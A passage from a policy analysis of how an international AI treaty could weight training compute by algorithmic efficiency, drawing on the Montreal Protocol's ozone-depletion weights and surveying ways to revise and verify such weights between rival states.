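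When a developer does both pre-training and post-training on a new model, the two should count toward the same ceiling, since otherwise the developer could move work from one stage to the other. This is harder to apply to existing models. When MIRI wrote its draft, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP, and many were freely available. If the treaty counted their past compute, they would already be over the ceiling and nobody could legally fine-tune them. If it ignored their past compute and allowed another 10^24 FLOP, developers could make them much stronger. MIRI's separate limit on post-training permits modest changes, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) retains it. The two ceilings imply a weight of 10 for post-training, but a developer can't use leftover pre-training allowance for post-training.

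Inference is better suited to a national total than training is. In a simplified example from Epoch AI, twice as many copies of a model use twice the inference compute and produce twice the output. If the worry is how much work a state's AI systems can do, adding up their inference makes sense, at least for models of similar ability. Combining that total with training would still be a mistake. On the figures from *AI Cap-and-Trade*, a year of OpenAI's inference takes about 7×10^26 FLOP, as much as 18 training runs the size of A. Under a combined total, a state could therefore train many frontier models by slightly restricting its chatbots.

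*AI Cap-and-Trade* limits only inference, partly because its authors feared that a cap on development would harm research. Their goals are lower emissions and better access for small companies. Trading allowances is reasonable for emissions because the effect on the climate is the same whichever company uses the electricity. The allowances are in units of electric power, which suits a limit on pollution. But a company with chips twice as efficient could do twice as much inference with the same allowance, so these units don't suit a limit on dangerous capability.

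Inference can also be part of training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference that serves users from inference that produces training data. If only training had a strict limit, a developer could use 5×10^24 FLOP to generate excellent answers and only 10^22 FLOP to train a model on them. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, which might not cover generating the answers. A treaty should therefore count inference as training whenever its output is used to train a model.

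Research experiments need different treatment because they mainly produce better methods, which can make every later run more efficient. In a shared basket, cancelling run A would free enough compute to repeat the experiments behind the transformer a million times, on Barnett's estimate of their size. MIRI's draft counts large-scale searches for good training settings as training runs if they update a model's parameters, but it leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored and relies on direct restrictions on research. A separate total for experiments would limit how many ideas a state could test, but it would miss discoveries that need little compute.

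### Should a state be able to trade run A for run C?

With a weight of 1,000 for biology, run C counts as 2×10^26 FLOP, so giving up run A would free only a fifth of what C needs. Even giving up five such runs would not protect anyone against a pathogen, because cancelling general models reduces the risk from those models and leaves C just as dangerous.

The reverse trade is worse. A state that cancelled C would give up 2×10^23 FLOP of actual compute and free 2×10^26 units, enough for a general model five times the size of A. The problem would grow if the treaty based each state's limit on its past use, as the Montreal Protocol did with 1986 consumption. A state that had trained C in the baseline year would receive five times the allowance it would have received for training A. It could then stop training biological models and use the whole allowance for general ones, so a heavy weight intended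 to restrain biological models would have let the state train larger general models.

The treaty should not allow either trade. It could put biological models in their own group, as the Protocol did with halons, and set a ceiling on each run. The factor of 1,000 would then be unnecessary, because multiplying both the runs and the ceiling by 1,000 would not change which runs exceed it. Executive Order 14110 worked this way in practice, since it compared each model's compute with one of two thresholds and never added the models' compute together.

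A general model trained partly on biological data could count in both groups. If run A's biological share were 1% (an invented figure), it would count as 4×10^25 FLOP against the general ceiling and 4×10^23 FLOP against the biological one. The Protocol already does something similar with HCFC-22, which has one weight for ozone loss and another for warming. Negotiators would still have to choose a biological ceiling, but they would not have to decide how many chatbots pose the same danger as one model trained on viral genomes.

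## Should the weights be fixed in the treaty or revised by scientists?

An AI treaty that uses weights also needs a rule for changing them. The ODPs in the Montreal Protocol's annexes determine each state's official totals. A second set appears in the scientific assessments that the parties receive about every four years. Scientists have revised this second set repeatedly, but the treaty's values have hardly changed since states agreed on them.

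### Treaty values and assessed values

OzonAction's *Ozone Depleting Potential (ODP) of Refrigerants* calls the treaty's numbers "reporting values" and says they provide standardisation. The table compares them with estimates from four assessments. The estimates up to 2014 come from OzonAction, and those for 2022 come from Burkholder and colleagues.

| Substance | Treaty | 1998 | 2010 | 2014 | 2022 | 2022 value ÷ treaty value |
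|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.69 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.66 | Not listed | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Halon-1301 | 10 | 13 | 15.9 | 15.2 | 17 | 1.7 |

All six treaty values are within a factor of two of the 2022 estimates, but a few others are further off. The treaty gives halon-1211 a weight of 3.0 and halon-2402 a weight of 6.0, while Burkholder and colleagues list 7.1 and 15.6. CFC-13, which is rare, has a treaty weight of 1.0 and an assessed value of 0.3.

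The estimates have both risen and fallen. The estimate for methyl bromide, a gas used to kill pests in soil and stored goods, rose from 0.37 in 1998 to 0.66 in 2010 and then fell to 0.57. The treaty's unchanged 0.6 is closer to the best estimate now than it was in 1998. OzonAction notes that the 1998 assessment mistakenly printed 0.57 instead of 0.37, an error that would have become legally binding if the treaty had automatically adopted each new estimate.

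No 2026 values are available yet. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, expects the full report of the next assessment at the end of the year, according to its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* page.

### How the parties can change an ODP

A footnote to Annex A of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* describes its ODPs as estimates that "will be reviewed and revised periodically". Article 2, paragraph 9 contains the procedure:

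1. The parties consider a change on the basis of the expert assessments that the treaty requires.
2. The Secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the industrialised ones.
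4. The decision binds every party. Unless it specifies another date, it takes effect six months after the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's official records, circulates it.

The paragraph does not specify who may propose a change, but only the parties can adopt one. If 100 developing and 40 industrialised countries vote, a change needs 94 votes in total, including at least 51 from developing countries and 21 from industrialised ones. A change supported by all 100 developing countries but only 20 industrialised ones would fail.

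Unlike an amendment, the result does not require ratification. The Protocol allows no reservations, and a state that withdraws remains bound for a year after giving notice. A state that lost the vote and gave notice immediately would therefore normally have to apply the new value for about six months.

The parties used this procedure in December 1995, when UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the weight of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. This appears to be the only listed ODP they have changed. Halon-2402 was listed as "to be determined" when the treaty opened for signature, and UNEP's *Decision I/9* (1989) gave it its first number, 6.0. The adjustments of 1997 and 1999 changed limits and dates but no ODPs. There may have been another revision, because *Class II Ozone-depleting Substances*, a US government table of HCFCs, mentions updates to some treaty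 numbers without identifying them.

The 2016 Kigali Amendment also fixed its global warming potentials in the text. The value for HCFC-22 is 1,810 in the amendment and 1,910 in the 2022 assessment.

### Why old values did little harm

Many errors in the treaty's ODPs had no effect on how much states could use. Methyl bromide, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform each have their own limit, set as a percentage of consumption in an earlier year. The same weight applies to both years, so it cancels out. Changing methyl bromide's ODP from 0.7 to 0.6 therefore changed the reported totals but not how many tonnes a state could use.

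Where several substances share a limit, only the ratio between their weights matters. Under the treaty's values, a state that gave up a tonne of halon-1301 could use 3.3 more tonnes of halon-1211. Under the 2022 values, it could use only 2.4 more. The treaty's weights for the two halons are too low by factors of 1.7 and 2.4, but the ratio between them is off by a factor of only 1.4.

Even that error did not matter for long, because a chemical's weight makes no difference once a state may use none of it. The limit on halons took effect in January 1992, and industrialised states had to stop using them almost entirely two years later.

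Stable values probably also made planning easier. According to OzonAction, funding agreements with developing countries record their maximum HCFC consumption in ODP-tonnes. At the treaty's weight of 0.055, a limit of 55 ODP-tonnes allows 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. At the 2022 value of 0.038, it would allow about 1,450 tonnes, so a scientific correction would have loosened a signed agreement by 45%. The treaty also protected investment more directly, by letting an industrialised state add to its 1986 baseline the output of factories already under construction or contract when the Protocol was agreed, if it finished them by the end of 1990.

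Errors in the weights would grow much faster in an AI treaty than in the ozone treaty, and the AI treaty would have less protection from them. Governments are unlikely to phase out all training, so the weights would matter for as long as the treaty lasted.

### How quickly an AI weight would become wrong

Suppose a treaty gives today's best training method a weight of 1 and keeps that weight for whatever method is best in later years. After one four-year assessment cycle, the correct weight would be 81 if efficiency rises threefold a year, or 1,296 if it rises sixfold. With the weight still at 1, a limit of 4×10^25 weighted FLOP, the size of run A, would permit a model that today's best method would need 3.2×10^27 or 5.2×10^28 FLOP to train.

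To keep the error below a factor of two, as the Protocol has for most substances, the treaty would have to update the weight every 7.6 months at the threefold rate and every 4.6 months at the sixfold rate. Even at Patel and Han's estimate of 1.57-fold a year, the lowest available, it would have to update the weight every 18 months.

The schedule of the ozone assessments would be too slow for AI weights. According to NOAA, the teams for the 2026 report formed in early 2025, journals had to accept all the papers it cites by 1 June 2026, and the final report is due on 31 December. In those last seven months, an AI weight would become wrong by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8, about as large an error as in the treaty's values for halon-1211 and halon-2402, which date from the late 1980s. If the parties waited for the full report and then followed the usual procedure, a new value would take effect at the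 start of 2028 at the earliest. By then it would be wrong by a factor of about 6 to 17.

A treaty could remove much of this error with a schedule that raised every weight by an agreed factor each year. If negotiators assumed threefold annual progress and the true rate was sixfold, the error after four years would be 16-fold instead of 1,296-fold. But such a schedule only has the same effect as lowering a cap on raw compute each year, and it does not correct for differences between developers.

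### Who should revise the weights?

The delay between proposing a new value and applying it would cause an error even if the value was exactly right.

| Rule | Delay | Error at threefold yearly progress | Error at sixfold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight fixed for four years | 48 months | 81 | 1,296 |
| Montreal procedure | At least 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| Expert decision with three months for objections | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
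| Automatic formula, after two weeks of tests | 2 weeks | 1.04 | 1.07 |

With a fixed table, every developer knows its weight in advance and no one can change it for political reasons. But developers would keep inventing methods that were not in the table. The Protocol faced a similar problem with HCFCs whose potency scientists could estimate only as a range, and it uses the highest value in the range. HCFC-235, with a range of 0.03 to 0.52, counts as 0.52. If the plausible range for run B's multiplier were 3 to 40, the same rule would count the run as 4×10^26 FLOP until better evidence was available. The developer would have a good reason to supply that evidence, but a range this wide could block a harmless run in the meantime.

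A standing panel of experts could revise the table of weights, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests for raw compute thresholds. Under the Montreal Protocol, scientists estimate the weights and governments decide whether to adopt them. If an AI panel could set binding weights, revisions would take effect with little delay, but governments would fight hard over who sat on the panel, because a single weight could determine whether a national company could train its next model.

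The panel would also need a rule for when to change a weight. It could, for example, change a listed weight only when its best estimate was more than double or less than half that weight. Under this rule, methyl bromide would have stayed at 0.6 through all the changes in its estimated ODP, while halon-1211 and halon-2402 would have been corrected. AI weights would change every few months, by about a factor of two each time. A smaller threshold would make the changes smaller but more frequent.

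A vote by the parties would keep governments in control, but it would be slow. The EU AI Act has a faster procedure. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission can amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member states, blocks it within three months. A treaty could likewise let the panel's figure take effect unless enough governments objected.

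In the example with 140 countries, suppose objections from just over a third would block the panel's figure. That is 47 countries, the same number that could defeat a proposal under the Montreal rules if every country voted. Blocking a change would be no easier than under those rules, but countries would not have to wait for a meeting. The EU is a limited precedent because the Commission can set only one threshold for all developers. An individual weight would apply to a particular company's method, so that company's government would have an obvious reason to object.

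The fastest option is an automatic formula. It could use the trigger from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a model that matches earlier performance with less compute:

new limit = old limit × (new lowest compute ÷ previous lowest compute)

Suppose the limit is 4×10^25 FLOP, and run A used the least compute of any run to reach its test score. Run B then reaches at least the same score with 10^25 FLOP. The limit falls to a quarter of its old value, or 10^25 FLOP. This cut slightly understates B's advantage, because B's method could have matched A's score with 8×10^24 FLOP.

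One unusual model could suddenly lower everyone's limit, as the steepest of MIRI's trend lines suggests. The formula could also respond to a distilled model, which may not reflect progress at the frontier. A developer that falsely claimed to have used very little compute would lower the limit for its rivals too. Honest developers would have reason to hide real advances, since announcing one would lower their own limit.

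As safeguards, the treaty could require a second developer to reproduce the result and allow the limit to fall by no more than half each quarter. The limit could still fall 16-fold in a year, enough to keep up with threefold or sixfold progress. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also recommends a broad set of tests and a substantial safety margin, but doesn't specify which tests to use.

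The best arrangement would probably combine these options. The treaty would fix the reference method, the tests and the calculation. A panel would repeat the calculation every few months and check for errors such as the misprinted methyl bromide value. The new weights would take effect after a short period for objections. Changing the calculation would need a vote, because the method of calculation affects which countries benefit from the unit.

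### Do past baselines have to change too?

The baseline problem arises if a treaty limits a country's yearly total to a percentage of its total in an earlier year, as the Montreal Protocol does. A ceiling on each training run needs no baseline, so it avoids the problem.

Methyl bromide shows what can go wrong. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes in 1991 and may use 75% of its 1991 level.

| Treatment of the baseline | Baseline in ODP-tonnes | Limit in ODP-tonnes | Limit in tonnes |
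|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.7 in both years | 700 | 525 | 750 |
| Weight of 0.6 in both years | 600 | 450 | 750 |
| Old baseline kept, weight now 0.6 | 700 | 525 | 875 |

If the baseline had stayed at 700 ODP-tonnes, the lower weight would have raised the real limit by a sixth. But the treaty defines the limit through the "calculated level" in 1991, which uses the ODPs in the annexes, so the new weight most naturally applies to the baseline as well. The baseline can be recalculated because the raw tonnages are on file.

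The same reasoning applies when scientists correct an error in an AI weight. Suppose run B was a country's only run in the baseline year, and the country's limit is 100% of that year's total of 5×10^25 effective FLOP. Better tests then show that the multiplier should have been 3.4, not 5. With the old baseline, the country could train a model by the same method with 1.47×10^25 FLOP, 47% more than run B used. With a recalculated baseline of 3.4×10^25 effective FLOP, it could use only as much compute as run B did.

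When the ODP of HCFC-22 changed, it was mostly because scientists had misjudged the gas, so the old figure was wrong for earlier years too. An AI developer's multiplier can also rise because its method has improved since the baseline year. In that case, the old multiplier was correct for the old method and should still be used for the baseline.

Suppose a country's only baseline run was run A, at 4×10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 1, and its developer now has a method three times as efficient. If the baseline stays the same, the country can use 1.3×10^25 FLOP of raw compute, enough to train a model equivalent to the one from run A. If the treaty applied the new multiplier to the baseline as well, the limit would rise to 1.2×10^26 effective FLOP, and the country could use 4×10^25 FLOP of raw compute. The multiplier would cancel out, as it did for methyl bromide, and the treaty would in effect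 limit raw compute.

A treaty should recalculate baselines when it corrects an error but not when methods improve, though one revision may involve both. New tests can change the scores of old models, as METR's larger set of tasks did. To separate such corrections from progress, the panel would have to run the new tests on the models from the baseline year. Developers would have to keep those models in working order, along with records of the raw compute, for as long as the limits depended on them.

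Replacing the reference method is harder still, because it changes how much one large run counts compared with many small ones. Recalculating every baseline with the new reference would still let each country repeat its baseline-year runs. But if a country had planned to merge its small runs into a large one, or to buy part of another country's allowance, its allowance would cover a different amount of compute than it had expected.

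The treaty would also have to specify which weight applies to a run under way when the table changes. Training can take months, so a new weight could make a lawful run illegal before it finished. Using the weight in force when training starts would prevent this, but developers would then hurry to start runs before an expected increase. Frequent revisions would reduce that temptation, because each increase would be smaller.

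## Could declared weights be checked without revealing training methods?

To verify a run's effective compute, inspectors have to confirm its raw compute and its efficiency multiplier. Raw compute leaves traces in chips, power supplies and logs. The multiplier depends on the training method, which companies keep as a trade secret and rival states would guard for strategic reasons. While a laboratory can estimate a gas's ODP from a sample, inspectors can learn less from a finished model. They can test how good it is, but its parameters contain no reliable record of how its developer trained it or how much compute that took.

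*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations declare how they use their large computing clusters and back up the declarations with technology that keeps their models confidential. Under a treaty with efficiency weights, each declaration would also include the multiplier.

Raw compute is much easier to check than a declared weight, at least at known sites. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. A detector that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. The detector doesn't count FLOP, but inspectors could estimate it by multiplying the hours of training by the number and speed of the chips. The main uncertainty would be utilisation. Ansari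 notes that H100 chips already contain FLOP counters, though Nvidia designed them for debugging and not to resist tampering. Secure meters could take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Undeclared sites are a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips.

### Re-running the method in a neutral facility

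The direct way to check a multiplier is to repeat the comparison on a smaller scale. Ansari describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for the two sides to agree on a neutral computing cluster, which both trust, and to check training records there. A treaty could use the same kind of facility to measure multipliers:

1. The parties agree on a reference method, a test and several sizes of training run.
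2. The developer brings its training code and data to the facility.
3. The facility trains models by both methods and records how much compute each needs to reach the same result.
4. It releases the ratio and erases everything else.

This measures the multiplier of the method the developer brought, but does not establish that the developer used that method in its real run. The facility's machines also have to process the code and data, so a single dishonest technician or hidden transmitter could leak the method.

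For run B, trials at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of full size would take about 1.1×10^23 FLOP by the developer's method. The same trials by the reference method would take five times as much if B's advantage were the same at every size. Together, the two sets would take 6.7×10^23 FLOP, which is about 7% of run B's compute, or three and a half weeks' work for 1,000 A100 chips at full utilisation. This would be practical for a few frontier runs a year but not for every run by every developer.

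### AlgoPerf, a contest in training speed

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, organises a contest called AlgoPerf that gives some idea of how such measurements work in practice. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced the contest. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which attracted 18 submissions from 10 teams.

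Each submission had to train eight models, for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, to a fixed standard on identical machines with eight V100 chips. Entrants could change the rule that updates a model's parameters, its starting state, and the choice and size of data batches. The organisers fixed the models, the datasets and the rest of the software. In one division, they tried five settings for each submission and kept the fastest, then repeated the process five times and took the median. That division's winner, Distributed Shampoo, was on average about 28% faster than the baseline. The other division allowed no separate tuning, and its winner was about 8% faster.

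Training in 28% less time on average corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.4, measured in time instead of FLOP, but the multiplier varied widely between tasks. Based on the published running times, Distributed Shampoo's multiplier was 1.05 for one of the speech-recognition models and 2.3 for a model that predicts the properties of molecules. Five submissions were each the fastest on at least one task. Even under strict rules, the choice of task could double a method's multiplier.

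Fair measurement also took a lot of work. The contest allowed two software frameworks, and the same training task could differ in speed by up to 60% between them. After the organisers improved their code, the differences were mostly within 12%. Counting FLOP would avoid part of this problem, because slow software doesn't necessarily perform more operations. Scoring took about 49,240 hours of machine time, or more than five and a half years on a single eight-chip machine.

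AlgoPerf leaves out most of what treaty negotiators would want to weigh. Entrants could not change the model's design or bring better data, and none of the tasks involved a language model that generates text one piece at a time. Patel and Han found that the largest gains came from better data, and Gundlach and colleagues found that they came from the transformer, so such a contest would miss both. A treaty facility would have to let developers change nearly everything except the test.

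The contest also relies on entrants wanting to win. Under a weighted limit, a developer would benefit if its method appeared slow, and it could submit the method with poor settings to achieve this. AlgoPerf's organisers chose settings from a range that each entrant supplied, which would be a mistake in a treaty. The facility would have to search for good settings itself, which would cost more, and it would know less about the method than its inventor does.

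### Testing the finished model

Inspectors can test the finished model instead of examining the training code. If the parties have measured how the reference method's loss falls with compute, the model's loss indicates its effective compute. Dividing that by the verified raw compute gives the multiplier.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a way to do such a test without seeing the model's parameters:

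1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as loss, and the developer discloses the model's basic design.
2. The developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the parameters. This is a short code that fixes them without revealing them.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test text.
4. The developer runs the model and returns its score with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the committed model produced the score but reveals nothing else about the parameters.

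The order of the steps stops the developer from training the model on the test. But the developer sees the test text, so each audit needs new material. The disclosed design may also be part of the secret method. For a model with 13 billion parameters, a proof covering 512 tokens takes 131 seconds to produce, and the auditor can check it in under half a second. Liang and colleagues got the 131 seconds by adding up separate benchmarks of the main operations, so a complete system might be slower. If the time rose in proportion to the number of tokens, a test of a million tokens would take about three days on one chip.

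The test would have to be very precise. If the transformer curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted were extrapolated far beyond their data, run A's loss would be 2.259 and run B's would be 2.251. An error of 0.01 in the loss could change B's multiplier by about a third. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded parameters, and rounding alone might shift the loss by that much. The treaty would need a generous margin for error to place B above or below a limit near 4×10^25 effective FLOP.

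A developer could also commit to a weaker model than the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests recording a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, when the developer trains, tests and deploys the model. Inspectors could re-run the end of training to confirm that it produces the model with that fingerprint. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is one to four years away. It would confirm that inspectors had the right model, but not that the model performed as well as it could on the test.

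### Running the audit inside secure hardware

Secure hardware could protect the secrets of both sides. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a chip that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. It also signs a statement of which program it ran. An audit could work as follows:

1. Both sides examine the audit program and agree on it.
2. The developer loads its model, and if necessary its training code and data, in encrypted form. The inspector loads the test text in the same way.
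3. The chip runs the program and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in.
4. The program releases only the result, and the inspector checks the signature.

The developer never sees the test, so inspectors can reuse it. The program could also perform the small-scale comparison from the neutral facility, without any technician being able to read the code.

Checking training with secure hardware takes much less computation than cryptographic proof. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that divides fine-tuning into blocks of steps and layers and saves the data at the edges of each block, so that an auditor can recompute any block later. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that saving the data and re-running sampled blocks in secure hardware added 11% to 36% to training time. For a model with 14 billion parameters, the system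 stored 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples. At that rate, a million samples would take roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

The guarantee depends on how secure the chip is. Ansari lists several past flaws in secure processors, including leaks through power use and timing, and says secure-hardware checks on AI chips still need research. If Nvidia holds the keys, a Chinese inspector has to trust an American company, and an American inspector would face the same problem with a Chinese chip.

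*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing this dependence with a gateway that hashes and timestamps all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the record. This would make it harder to invent a false history after training, but the gateway would not measure efficiency or show whether the declared work complies with a treaty.

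### Proving that training followed a committed procedure

In the most ambitious option, the developer commits to its starting model, data and training rule, and produces a zero-knowledge proof that each step followed from the one before. An inspector who checks all the proofs knows, without learning the hidden parts, that the declared procedure produced the final model. This option needs neither a neutral facility nor a trusted chip.

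Such a proof identifies the method without showing how good it is, so it does not provide a multiplier. A treaty would still need small trials to measure the multiplier, but the proof could confirm that the developer used the same method in the full run.

The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training "substantially harder" than proving inference, because training is longer, often random, and far more complex. *VeriLoRA* (2025) claims the first zero-knowledge proofs for fine-tuning large language models with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. It reports that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, proofs took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the steps themselves. At the highest ratio, 10,000 steps that take four minutes in total to compute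 would take 29 days to prove and nearly five days to check.

| Procedure | Largest language model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a model's answers | 31 billion parameters, according to the company Attestable | 53 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Proving a finished model's score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |
| Saving fine-tuning data and re-running samples in secure hardware | 14 billion parameters | 11% to 36% more training time |
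| Proving every step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | 5,000 to 11,100 times the ordinary step, measured at 7 billion |

Attestable's figures come from a company blog post that was not peer reviewed. None of these systems has proved a large language model's pre-training, the source of run B's advantage. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that does prove full training steps, but each step took about 15 minutes for an image classifier that is tiny by modern standards.

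Checking a random sample is far cheaper. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer divides a run into segments, saves the model at the start and end of each, and commits to all of them. A random draw then decides which segments a verifier will re-run. If a share f of the segments is false, the chance that k checks miss all of them is:

(1 − f)^k

When 1% of segments are false, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If run B had 10,000 segments, those checks would take 3% of its compute, or 3×10^23 FLOP.

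However, whoever re-runs a segment needs to know the training method. *OVIG* (2026), a related system, publishes the training rule before training begins. That works when a customer hires someone to train a model, but not between rival states. For them, the checks would have to take place in secure hardware or a neutral facility. Xia and colleagues suggest replacing the re-runs with zero-knowledge proofs of randomly chosen steps. If run B had 100,000 steps and each proof took 5,000 times as long as the step, 300 proofs would take 15 times as long as the whole training run on the same hardware.

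### When the gain appears only at full scale

A small trial can badly understate a method's advantage if that advantage grows with compute. In the earlier example, run B had a fivefold advantage at full size but looked slightly worse than the reference in a trial at 1% of that size.

Trials at several sizes would show the trend. If B's multiplier grew as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would be 0.14, 0.34 and 0.84 at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and extending the trend to 10^25 FLOP would give 5. But an estimate of the growth rate that was 25% too low would give 3.2, and one that was 25% too high would give 7.8. Run B's effective compute could then be anywhere from 3.2×10^25 to 7.8×10^25 FLOP, so inspectors couldn't be sure that it exceeded run A's.

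Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can confirm that someone did a calculation correctly, but not that its result holds at a larger scale. Testing the finished model does help, because the model already reflects any gain at full scale. The reference curve must then extend far enough for the comparison, but the parties need to measure it only once for all developers. Run A would supply a reference result at 4×10^25 FLOP, close to the 5×10^25 that B's result implies. As models improve, however, they would eventually surpass any reference run that the parties were willing to pay for.

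### When the developer withholds its best method

A developer could take last year's method to the neutral facility and use a better one in its real training run. The small trials would not expose this, but random checks of the real run would. A developer that used a different method throughout would fail almost every check, so checking a few segments would be enough. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include cryptographic proof of training and three include re-running declared work.

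An advantage hidden in the data or the starting model is harder to find. Re-running a segment can confirm that the developer used the data it declared, but not where the data came from. If a stronger model had written part of the data, the run would pass every check even though its multiplier reflected compute spent outside that run. Inspectors would have to trace the data back to earlier runs, perhaps in another country.

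A test of the finished model would detect a hidden advantage whatever its source, provided that the results reflected the model's full ability. The most useful audit would therefore test the final model on secret text inside secure hardware, and use random checks to confirm that the declared run had produced it. This audit needs no small trials and reveals little about the training method. It would still come too late to prevent the training run, and it would miss a model trained at a site unknown to inspectors.

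### A yes or no instead of a multiplier

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a solution called an information barrier, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. A radiation detector sends its readings to a sealed computer, which compares them with agreed criteria, such as the presence of plutonium above a certain mass. The inspector sees only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the device will not leak the readings, and the inspector has to trust that the owner has not rigged it.

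Inspectors could apply the same principle under an AI treaty by checking only whether a run's effective compute is within the limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes sealed hardware that could confirm that a training run met a set of requirements without revealing its technical parameters or exact test results. If this hardware were scarce, inspectors could reserve it for evaluating the final model.

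An AI developer's declaration is harder to check than a warhead because the developer has to show that its model is no better than declared, and a good model can easily perform badly. A warhead's owner has to show that plutonium is present, which is hard to fake. An information barrier would keep the developer's training method secret, but it would also hide signs that might make an inspector suspicious of a low score.

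Inspectors could work out a multiplier from yes-or-no answers if they could ask repeatedly whether it exceeds a limit, choosing a new limit each time. If they knew that the multiplier was between 1 and 40, five answers would narrow it to a range whose top is about 12% above its bottom. To prevent this, the treaty would have to fix the limit in advance and allow only one question per run.

Raw compute can also reveal a developer's multiplier. If the limit is 4×10^25 effective FLOP, run B's developer may use up to 8×10^24 FLOP of raw compute. A rival that knows the limit and the verified raw compute can divide the first by the second and get the multiplier, 5, if it assumes that the developer used its full allowance. The developer could disguise its multiplier by using less compute than the treaty allows, but its model would be weaker.

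The sealed hardware could also keep raw compute secret and release only the final yes or no. However, the power use and chip counts that help inspectors verify compute would also help a rival estimate it from outside. If the rival's estimate of compute were accurate to within a factor of two, its estimate of the multiplier would be too.

This matters less if the developer sells the model, because anyone can then test it and compare its score with an estimate of its training compute. An official multiplier would add little. If a state keeps the model to itself, the multiplier could be the first solid evidence of who is ahead. A state that discovered it was behind might want to leave the treaty, and a state that was ahead would have good reason to refuse the audit.

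## Could rival states agree on a weighting?

A weight determines how much of a limit each country's training uses up, so governments would judge it partly by its effect on their own training. A raw count is more restrictive for a country with many chips, and an efficiency weight is more restrictive for a country that gets strong models out of few chips. Suppose a country rich in chips trained run A and a country short of chips trained run B.

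| Ceiling on each run | Effect on run A's country | Effect on run B's country |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 raw FLOP | Must cut A's compute by 75% | Can repeat B unchanged |
| 4×10^25 effective FLOP | Can repeat A unchanged | Must cut B's compute by 20% |

A's country would prefer the ceiling on effective compute, and B's country would prefer the one on raw compute. With a raw ceiling, B's country could train models with five times the effective compute of any model its rival could train by the reference method.

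### The United States and China

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips, not counting smuggled ones, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, about 14 times as much, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese developers also rent chips abroad, so ownership understates what they can use. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reaches a similar figure for training compute, a 16-fold American advantage, as reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

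Leading Chinese models are nevertheless only about 6.5 months behind. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, summarises the Institute's explanation that a 16-fold lead in compute should put American models about 13 months ahead, but Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that by distilling American models. These figures allow a rough estimate of the multiplier. If equal periods of progress correspond to equal ratios of compute, 6.5 months corresponds to a factor of 4, since 13 months corresponds to 16 (4 × 4). Chinese developers would then have a sixteenth of American developers' training compute but a quarter of their effective compute, giving a multiplier of about 4, compared with 5 for Run B.

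On this estimate, China gains from a limit measured in raw FLOP and the United States from one measured in effective compute. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that the two countries' methods would be equally good without distillation. It also comes from an institute that has urged the US government to further restrict China's access to chips.

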